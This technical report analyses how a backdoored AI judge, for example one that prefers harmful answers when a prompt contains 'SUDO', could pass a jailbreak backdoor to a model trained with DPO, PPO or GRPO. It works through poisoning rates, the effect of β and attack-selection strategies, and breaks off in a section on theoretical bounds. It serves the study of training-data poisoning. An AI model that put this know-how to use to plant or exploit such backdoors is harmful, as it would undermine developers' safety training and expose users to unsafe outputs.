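# Direct preference optimization and online reinforcement learning as routes for backdoors from an AI judge to a trained model

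## How a judge's verdicts reach a model in training

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same request is better. At first, people supplied most of these comparisons. Many developers now get them from a second language model, partly to save money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, put the cost at less than a tenth of what human annotators charge. Researchers call the model that gives these verdicts the judge and the model that learns from them the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts.

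Suppose someone has tampered with the judge. It normally ranks a refusal to help with a burglary above a set of burglary instructions, but it ranks the instructions first when the request contains a secret word such as "SUDO". A developer who tests the judge without the word finds nothing wrong and uses it to train an assistant. The assistant may learn the same flaw and refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word. Whether it does may depend on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually learns from a fixed set of judged pairs of answers, while methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) have the assistant write new answers during training and reinforce the ones that score well.

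Security researchers call a planted behaviour of this kind a backdoor. It appears only when a trigger, such as a word, phrase or style of writing, is present. "SUDO" in the user's request is a prompt-side trigger. A response-side trigger is in the answer being judged. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack with a response-side trigger, in which the adversary controls both the judge and one of the models it grades, and the judge inflates that model's scores. A policy that learns from a judge with a prompt-side trigger may learn to misbehave when users type the trigger. If the trigger is response-side, the policy is more likely to learn to write it into its own answers, because doing so raises its score.

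The "SUDO" example comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, which simulated a dishonest human annotator, not an AI judge, who adds the word to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Most experiments on this question also corrupt the comparison data directly. A corrupted judge would produce similar data, but it can also go on giving verdicts after the data is complete, and its trigger may fire only some of the time. *BadJudge* did put the backdoor in a judge, but it examined unfair evaluation of finished models. Neither kind of study tests how a backdoored judge affects a model in training, which matters because judges are already used there. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of attacks on judges, lists reinforcement learning pipelines among the places where people now deploy them.

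### From a comparison to a number

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one with the label "chosen" and one with the label "rejected". To train on such pairs, developers need a rule that connects a comparison to some underlying measure of quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in this form:

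$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward, a number for how well $y$ answers $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and three points about 95%.

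The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison, so pairwise data cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. A backdoor therefore has to change the gap between answers. Rando and Tramèr state their goal in terms of this gap. The harmless answer should have the higher reward without the trigger, and the harmful answer should have it when the trigger is in the prompt.

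A reward model is a network that developers train on preference pairs to score any answer. It is often a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes strongly to reverse the order. Swapping the labels on a pair reverses the order that training favors, and the loss is computed the same way whether the labels are honest or dishonest.

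### The reference model and β

Maximizing reward alone tends to go wrong, because the policy can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. So developers penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

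The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every answer $y$ for a prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the policy writes. The reward model $r_\phi$ has weights $\phi$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the policy before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this divergence.

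This problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability raised or lowered according to its reward, and a smaller β makes differences in reward matter more.

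In a toy example, the reference model complies with a burglary request 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, and a corrupted reward model scores compliance two points above refusal whenever "SUDO" appears. With this same reward model, the ideal policy complies with triggered requests about 7% of the time when β is 1, about 36% when β is 0.5, and over 99% when β is 0.2. Actual training never reaches the ideal policy, but the same trend appears in practice. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that lower β made poisoning more effective under DPO.

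### Fixed pairs and DPO

The simplest route from judge to policy starts with the judge comparing two answers to each prompt. Lee and colleagues show the judge the task instructions and both answers, then read off the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" as the name of the better answer. They run every comparison in both orders and average the results, because language models often favour whichever answer comes first (or last). This produces a soft verdict such as 60% to 40%, which a developer can round by labelling the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected".

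The judge's work ends there. The verdicts sit in a file, and the developer could delete the judge before training starts. DPO then trains the policy on the file, with no separate reward model and no new answers. It can do without the reward model because of the exact solution above. Rafailov and colleagues turned that equation around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

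$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

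The symbols mean the same as before, except that $\mathcal{D}$ now holds complete preference pairs, and the average is over those stored pairs instead of answers from the policy. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Training raises the relative probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect. If the judge saw "SUDO" and chose the burglary instructions, DPO raises the relative probability of those instructions after that prompt.

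DPO datasets differ in which models wrote the answers. The original DPO recipe samples answers from the reference model. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names UltraFeedback and the data behind the open model Tülu 3 as prominent examples. Tülu 3's developers mixed some answers from the model in training into a larger pool from other models. For two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took every chosen answer from a large model and every rejected answer from a small one. If the label depends only on which model wrote the answer, as that pairing suggests, a judge's trigger can have very little effect on the labels.

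When the model that produced a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers alone before DPO. In poisoned pairs, the chosen answers to triggered prompts are the harmful ones, so this step would also train the policy on them.

### A reward model in the middle

In the longer route, the judge labels a set of pairs exactly as before, but the developer uses the labels to train a reward model, and the policy then learns by reinforcement. Lee and colleagues call this version canonical RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They point out that it distils the judge: the reward model is a smaller, approximate copy of the judge's taste. (For the reinforcement step they used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. The structure is the same.)

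In each round of PPO training, the policy writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. The training code then subtracts the penalty for straying from the reference model, $\beta(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$. PPO adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, and it limits the size of each adjustment so that one batch of scores that are high by chance cannot change the policy too much.

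This process uses the judge's verdicts once, to train the reward model. After that, they influence the policy only through what the reward model learned from them. The judge compared answers from an earlier model, often the policy's own starting point. The policy trains on its own answers, which the judge has never evaluated. As the policy changes, its answers look less and less like the ones in the reward model's training data, and Lee and colleagues describe the reward model as going "stale". Some developers respond by periodically having the judge compare answers from the latest policy and retraining the reward model on the results.

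A backdoor has to survive two rounds of learning here. The reward model must learn the rule "with this word, harmful beats harmless" from a limited number of pairs, and then apply it to answers nobody labelled. The policy must then learn the behaviour from the reward model's scores, which it can do only if it sometimes writes a harmful answer for the reward model to score highly. Rando and Tramèr's attacker could not write or label answers in the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr flag as crucial their assumption that developers reuse the same prompts in both stages, so that "SUDO" appears again while the policy trains. If developers used fresh, clean prompts, the policy would have no chance to learn what the word does.

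### Live scoring

The judge can also compare answers throughout training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with the DPO loss. At each step, the current policy writes two answers to a sampled prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy is updated on that one pair. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the resulting loss, which is the DPO formula above with pairs from the current policy instead of a stored dataset.

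DPO does not always use fixed data. Ordinary DPO trains on fixed answers and learns directly from the judge's verdicts, whereas PPO samples new answers during training and learns from a reward model trained on the verdicts. Online DPO samples new answers but uses no reward model, so it can help show which of these two differences matters.

Other forms of live scoring use a number instead of a choice. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10, took the average of the ratings weighted by the judge's probability for each, and fed the result to reinforcement learning as the reward. More recent work often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the policy writes several answers to one prompt and training reinforces those that beat the group. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives the calculation for answer number $i$:

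$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mu}{\sigma_S + \varepsilon}$$

$S_i$ is the judge's score for the answer, $\mu$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if a prompt contains "SUDO", the tampered judge might score three refusals 1 each and one set of harmful instructions 9. The normalized scores are then about +1.7 for the instructions and about −0.6 for each refusal, so training makes the instructions more likely and the refusals less likely.

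Under live scoring, the judge scores answers the policy has just written, with no reward model in between. The judge's weights usually stay fixed throughout training. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for instance, one fixed 14-billion-parameter model scores four answers per prompt in the standard GRPO set-up. A backdoor in such a judge can act at any step of the run where prompts contain its trigger. Sometimes the developer doesn't control the judge because another company hosts it. *Judging the Judges* (2026), for example, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on scores from judges accessed through commercial providers' interfaces.

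Many of these systems add a written rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *Many Voices, One Reward* generates the rubric once per prompt, stores it, and then asks the judge yes-or-no questions about each answer. This gives a trigger in the prompt a second place to act, the model that writes the rubric. If the trigger corrupted the rubric, the criteria would stay fixed while the judge scored new answers during training, so they would affect every later answer to that prompt even if the judge itself were not compromised.

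Live verdicts can clearly change the policy's behavior. When Guo and colleagues asked their judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average answer fell from about 120 tokens (word fragments) to about 40. A hidden trigger that fires on a small fraction of prompts is harder to pass on to the policy than this open instruction, which applied to every prompt.

### Counting poison and counting success

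The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has corrupted. Rando and Tramèr, as well as Pathmanathan and colleagues, used the same public set of 42,537 pairs of harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, so a rate of 0.5% means about 212 corrupted pairs.

The share of the judge's training data that an attacker poisons to plant a backdoor is different from the share of the policy's preference pairs that the judge then mislabels. *BadJudge* reports the first, which is 1% in its headline example. The second depends on how often the trigger occurs in the prompts and how reliably the judge reacts to it. If 0.5% of 42,537 prompts contain the trigger word and the judge reverses its verdict on nine in ten of those, about 190 pairs carry corrupted labels. If no prompt contains the word, the backdoor corrupts no labels, however badly compromised the judge is.

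Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. It means little unless it is compared with the same figure for tests without the trigger, since a model that complies with a third of harmful requests anyway will look partly backdoored. Several of the main studies report other measures instead, which do not convert neatly into ASR or each other. Rando and Tramèr measure a poisoned reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it still gives the safe answer the higher reward when the trigger is in the prompt. Pathmanathan and colleagues use a clean reward model to rate the policy's answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger, and take the difference as a "poison score". They also ask GPT-4 to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5.

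### What it means to leak more

The claim that one training method passes on a backdoor more easily than another has two quite different readings.

One way to compare the two training methods is by how much poisoned data an attacker needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with an attacker who wants to bring the trained policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of a target policy by adding as few preference pairs as possible. Distance here is the total difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign. By this measure, the method that needs fewer added pairs passes on backdoors more easily.

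The comparison can also be about how broadly a backdoor works. A backdoor that works only on burglary questions, because the poisoned pairs were about burglary, is a smaller problem than a universal backdoor, which works on prompts and topics absent from the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr cared mainly about this breadth. They contrast their attack, which needed more poisoned data but worked on unseen prompts, with earlier poisoning of plain supervised fine-tuning, which took only around 100 examples but limited the backdoor to chosen subjects. A method can therefore look safer by one measure and worse by the other, and a study that tests only on prompts resembling the poisoned ones cannot show how broadly a backdoor works.

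The number of corrupted pairs an attack needs also depends on how they are chosen. Random poisoning corrupts a random sample of the dataset. In selected poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples expected to do the most damage. Pathmanathan and colleagues, for instance, trained a clean policy and ranked every pair by its influence on the DPO loss. A tampered judge reverses its verdict on whichever pairs contain the trigger, without comparing pairs across the dataset, so results from random poisoning are probably the closer guide to what it could do, unless the attacker can also choose which prompts contain the trigger word.

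## Why the same poisoned preference can act differently under each method

If one developer runs DPO on a file of poisoned preference pairs, and another trains a reward model on the same file and then runs PPO, in theory they get the same model. Both methods aim at the exact solution given earlier, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the two methods as views of one problem.

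*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model return the same policy under three assumptions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, the network must be able to express the best policy, and both training runs must reach their true optimum. The result holds however few preference pairs there are and however little of the space of answers they cover. It also holds whether or not the labels are honest, so under these assumptions a poisoned preference has the same effect on both models. If one method passes on more of a backdoor, the cause must be that real training breaks at least one of the assumptions.

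### One triggered prompt, worked through

Take a harmful request that contains the trigger. The reference model refuses it with probability 0.999 and gives the planted answer, the harmful instructions, with probability 0.001. The corrupted judge prefers the planted answer in 73% of comparisons, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a reward gap of about 1. At the shared optimum, the odds of the planted answer against refusal are

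$$\frac{\pi(\text{planted})}{\pi(\text{refusal})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\times \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. With β at 0.1 the exponential is about 22,000 and the policy gives the planted answer about 96% of the time. With β at 1 it is about 2.7, and the planted answer appears about 0.3% of the time, hardly more often than before training. The table gives the share of planted answers for three strengths of preference.

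| Judge prefers the planted answer in | Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% of comparisons | 0.5 | 13% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 73% of comparisons | 1 | 96% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 95% of comparisons | 3 | over 99.9% | 29% | 2% |

The penalty for diverging from the reference model explains the jump between columns. A policy that gives the planted answer 96% of the time makes it about 960 times as likely as the reference model does, and the logarithm of 960 is about 6.9. At β = 1, each planted answer earns one point of reward but incurs a penalty of 6.9 points. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.69 points, so the reward exceeds it. The two answers become equally likely when the reward gap between them reaches 6.9β. At β = 0.1, the judge has to favour the planted answer about two times in three to produce that gap.

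Low values are normal for DPO. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give 0.1 to 0.5 as the usual range, and Pathmanathan and colleagues ran most of their poisoning experiments at 0.1. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, went down to 0.03. At that value, a judge that favoured the planted answer only 55% of the time would be enough for even odds. With no penalty at all, the best policy gives the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse".

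The example assumes that the file records the judge's split, with 73 verdicts for the planted answer and 27 for refusal. If a developer rounds each verdict to the likelier answer, the planted answer wins every time in the file. No finite reward gap fits such a file, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. Under both methods, rounding makes a mildly corrupted judge look like a fully corrupted one.

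β is also the most mundane reason for two real runs to differ. In PPO it is weighed against the reward model's scores, and if the developer rescales those scores, the same β no longer buys the same amount of drift. A PPO run at "β = 0.1" and a DPO run at "β = 0.1" may be aiming at different columns of the table.

### Waiting for the planted answer

PPO can reinforce only responses the policy generates, and at the start of training the policy refuses the triggered prompt 999 times in 1,000. The high score for the planted answer has no effect until the policy generates it.

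As an illustration, assume the policy has a 0.1% chance of giving the planted answer each time it answers a triggered prompt. This figure is invented and stays fixed during training. With one answer per prompt, the chance of seeing at least one planted answer over $n$ triggered prompts is $1 - 0.999^n$. In the Anthropic harmlessness set, a 0.5% poisoning rate gives 212 triggered prompts and a chance of about 19%, while a 5% rate gives 2,127 prompts and a chance of about 88%. The number of triggered prompts therefore matters in two ways in PPO, because these prompts teach the reward model and also give the policy chances to produce the planted answer. Rando and Tramèr make the same point about exploration.

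Seeing the planted answer once is also far from enough for the policy to learn it. At the 5% poisoning rate, the policy in the example writes about two planted answers in the whole run. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor did emerge at about that rate, and two samples could hardly have produced it, so their policy probably started with a probability well above 0.001 of writing the planted answer. They had included the poisoned pairs in the supervised fine-tuning before PPO, which trained the starting policy on harmful answers to triggered prompts. They did this for simplicity, and report that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. If poisoned fine-tuning raised the starting probability to 5%, 212 triggered prompts would yield about 11 planted answers, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 50,000.

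Sampling more answers per prompt has a similar effect. With four per prompt, a common number in GRPO, the chance at the 0.5% rate rises from 19% to 57%. Swamy and colleagues drew 25 answers per prompt in their online version of DPO, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers as a pair. With 25 answers, the chance is over 99%. About one triggered prompt in 40 would have a planted answer among its 25, and a poisoned reward model would tend to rank it first.

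If the dataset already contains the planted answer labeled "chosen", DPO trains the policy toward it from the first step, however unlikely the policy was to write it. An attacker who edits the data can insert that answer, but a corrupted judge can only choose between the two answers it is given. Suppose the developer follows the original DPO recipe and samples both answers from the reference model, and each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the planted answer. For 212 triggered prompts, that makes 424 samples and only about a 35% chance that even one pair contains a planted answer. In all the other pairs, the judge compares two refusals, so its backdoor has no harmful answer to prefer.

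How much DPO helps a poisoning attack therefore depends on where the answers came from. Rando and Tramèr note that their preference data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues also used, did not come from the models they trained. A corrupted judge has many more harmful answers to prefer in a stored pool from many models, some of them unsafe, than in fresh samples from a model that nearly always refuses.

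The effect of a response-side trigger depends on how often the trigger occurs naturally. If the judge overrates answers that contain a rare string, the policy will almost never write that string by chance, and stored answers won't contain it unless someone put it there. If the trigger is a common phrase or a style of writing, such as a certain kind of opening sentence, it will appear early and often in training under both methods.

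The sampling argument can also overstate PPO's difficulty, because a real reward model gives partial credit. If it scores an evasive half-answer above a flat refusal when the trigger is present, the policy can move toward the full planted answer in small steps. The experiments on sparse reward under live scoring, covered later in this report, bear on how often this happens.

### How DPO weighs a reversed pair

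The DPO loss treats the policy as its own reward model. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\rho(y)$ for the reward that the policy implies, with $\rho(y)$ the ratio of policy to reference probability as before, and let $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the lead of the chosen answer. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its slope with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model never changes, so the weights affect $u$ only through $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Multiplying the two parts together gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive, here for a single pair:

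$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\;\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the rejected answer well above the chosen one, and close to 0 when the policy already agrees with the label.

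On the first step the policy equals the reference model, so every implied reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight on a triggered pair shrinks as the policy shifts toward the labeled answer. In the worked example, 73 labels favor the planted answer and 27 favor refusal, and their gradients cancel at $u = 1$, the optimum in the table. At β = 0.1, the policy reaches that point by multiplying the odds of the planted answer by about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%. With a smaller β, the policy must move further from the reference model before a pair's weight shrinks, so the pair keeps a strong influence on training for longer.

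Consider a simplified policy with two possible answers and one adjustable score for each, which it converts into probabilities. When a preference pair labels the planted answer as chosen, DPO's initial gradient on that answer's score has size β/2, or 0.05 at β = 0.1, whatever the answer's starting probability. In reinforcement learning, the expected initial gradient is the reward gap between the answers times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the planted answer's probability. With a gap of 1 and $p$ = 0.001, that is about 0.001. The two methods use different step sizes, so the fifty-fold difference means little by itself, but the dependence on $p$ holds whatever the step sizes. If the planted answer were ten times rarer, the gradient from reinforcement learning would be about ten times smaller, while DPO's would be unchanged.

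The weight also explains which reversed labels do the most harm. Consider three pairs after training on honest data, and then reverse their labels:

- The policy puts the honest answer 3 points ahead. With the honest label the pair had a weight of about 0.05. With the label reversed it has about 0.95.
- The policy rates the two answers equally. The weight is 0.5 either way.
- The policy already disagreed with the honest label by 3 points. Reversing the label drops the weight from 0.95 to 0.05, and the "poison" teaches almost nothing new.

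Most pairs in a poisoned file are still honest, so the policy keeps learning the honest ranking from them. A reversed pair that strongly contradicts this ranking keeps a weight near 1 until the policy learns that the trigger marks an exception. Pathmanathan and colleagues' selected poisoning uses exactly these pairs, and they describe the result as maximizing the error of clean training.

But the weight alone can't explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues' selected poison worked as well as random poison used at about eight times the rate. The weight never exceeds 1, so a confidently ranked pair gets at most twice the pull of a neutral one at any given step. Another likely reason is that the most confidently ranked pairs set a plain refusal against plain compliance, so they teach the planted behaviour more clearly than pairs of two middling answers.

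A reward model's loss has exactly the same form as DPO's, with the reward model's scores in place of DPO's implied ones, so it should also weigh reversed confident pairs most heavily. Yet Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the most harmful conversations, as measured by a clean reward model, worked about as well as poisoning random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make carefully chosen poison less effective. That may be right for the final policy, but Rando and Tramèr saw little gain from selection even in the reward model, before any PPO training. They measured confidence with a separate reward model, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used the DPO policy itself, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

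### Where the refusals go

DPO trains only the relative probability of the two answers in a pair, so it can satisfy a poisoned label either by making the planted answer common or by making refusal rare and letting other text replace it. Feng and colleagues found that the slope of the loss with respect to $\rho(y_w)$ is $\rho(y_l)/\rho(y_w)$ times the slope with respect to $\rho(y_l)$. The slopes are equal at the start, but once the chosen answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected answer. On a poisoned pair the rejected answer is the refusal, so DPO may become better at removing refusals than at installing the planted text. Feng and colleagues derived these slopes for probabilities taken in isolation and left experiments for later.

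Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme case. The reference model splits its probability evenly between answers 1 and 2 and never gives answer 3. The only preference pair says that 1 beats 2. A policy that gives answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 nine-tenths of the time minimizes the DPO loss, because it never gives answer 2. PPO can't reach this policy, because its exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability, which is zero for answer 3. From this they conclude that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but not the reverse.

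The example doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues' theorem, because it depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, where DPO's implied reward is undefined. Language models give every answer a nonzero probability. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the implied reward as poorly calibrated wherever the reference probability is small, as it is for a planted answer to a triggered prompt. In the worked example, a starting probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would cut the planted share at β = 0.1 from 96% to 69%, and nobody measures such probabilities with much precision.

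Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where the preference pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered answers, but PPO samples such answers and applies the penalty to them, which kept their probabilities down.

The effect is large in real language models, even without poisoned data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, in which the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens as intended while the probability of both falls. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct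 to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

"Unintentional Unalignment" traces likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer, mainly to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. A poisoned pair that marks burglary instructions as better than a refusal seems to contain very different answers, so DPO may raise the probability of the planted answer roughly as intended. But many pairs in a harmlessness dataset contain two answers that are both somewhat evasive or both somewhat harmful, and reversing those preferences could shift probability to almost any kind of answer. Displacement also makes backdoors harder to measure under DPO. Unpoisoned pairs alone can make a model more compliant, with or without the trigger, so an experimenter who tests only triggered prompts would mistake this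 for a successful attack.

### What a reward model spreads

So far the comparison has mostly favoured PPO, but its reward model can spread the backdoor more widely than DPO does. In the worked example, the 0.001 probability of "the planted answer" has to cover every way of writing burglary instructions, because any single hundred-word answer is extremely unlikely. DPO raises the probability of the exact texts in its pairs and relies on the network's shared weights to carry the change over to other wordings and requests. A reward model can score any answer. If it has learned a general rule that harmful answers are better when the trigger word is present, it rewards every harmful answer the policy produces on every triggered prompt in the run, including answers unlike anything in the poisoned pairs.

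Reward models can learn a backdoor from poisoned preferences. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, randomly poisoning 0.5% of the pairs cut a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on unseen conversations containing the trigger from 73% to about 43%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. Supervised fine-tuning alone, on datasets with 5% and 10% poison, did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics. Rando and Tramèr attribute the generalization to PPO, but their experiments don't separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of training the policy on its own answers to thousands of prompts. They also didn't test DPO, which learns from both answers in each pair and could generalize better than fine-tuning on only the chosen answers.

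Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on clean data. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies from the same three starting models (of 2 and 7 billion parameters) and tested how well each picked the better answer in unseen pairs. On pairs from the training distribution, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of runs. On pairs from other datasets, the ordinary reward model was ahead in over 90% of runs, and it stayed ahead in separate tests that changed only the prompts or only the source of the answers. DPO's implied reward lost 3 percentage points of accuracy on average and 7 at most.

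The three-point margin is modest, but it compounds when the reward is used to label new data. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label fresh answers for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with DPO's implied reward. If poisoned rules generalize the way good ones do, a policy trained against an explicit reward model should pick up a broader backdoor than one trained with DPO.

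To find the cause, Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on the same summarization data from the same checkpoint. The ordinary reward model was still more accurate, even on held-out pairs from the same data. Requiring the reward to be a sum of word-by-word probabilities, as it is for a policy, lowered accuracy, and tying it to a reference model lowered it further. Their explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer examples to learn to check. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy ranked the policy's summaries nearly as well as one the policy's size.

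It is unclear how well that explanation fits a jailbreak backdoor. The reward model has only a short rule to learn, since it already distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones and needs only to reverse its ranking when the trigger is present. But the policy also has little to learn, because a pretrained model can usually write the harmful text already and the backdoor only has to make it do so. If writing is no harder than checking here, the advantage that Swamy and colleagues found for summaries could shrink to very little. The advantage should be larger for a planted behaviour that takes skill, such as inserting a subtle flaw into working code.

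The two forces also interact. A broad rule in the reward model makes more of the policy's samples count as planted behaviour, which shortens the wait described above, but it can't reward an answer that never appears. Running DPO before online training can make that answer more likely to appear. Swamy and colleagues got their best summaries with this sequence, using the same pairs for DPO and the reward model. If those pairs were poisoned, DPO could raise the planted answer from very rare to uncommon, and online training could then make it more frequent. None of these studies tested the sequence with a trigger.

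Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can only lose information from its training pairs, and that sampling from the policy adds none. A corrupted judge that scores fresh answers during training can add information, because it gives a new verdict for each triggered prompt.

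## Theoretical bounds on the number of poisoned pairs needed

Nika and colleagues derive bounds on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to steer training towards a target policy. They compare DPO with a learner that trains a reward model first, which they call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In their theory, DPO is harder to poison than RLHF when the target is far from the reference model, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues concluded from experiments that DPO is easier to poison.

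### A simplified learner and a very capable attacker

The models in the theory are much simpler than a language model. A fixed feature vector with norm at most 1 represents each pair of prompt and answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\omega$. The policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of another weighted sum of the features, with weights $\theta$. Freezing a network and training only its last layer would give roughly this model.

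The attacker knows the clean data, the reference model and the training method, and can build a pair whose two answers differ in their features by any chosen amount. According to Nika and colleagues, doing this for a language model means taking one answer and finding a second at approximately the right distance and direction from it in embedding space. A corrupted judge cannot build such pairs, because it only chooses between the two answers it receives.

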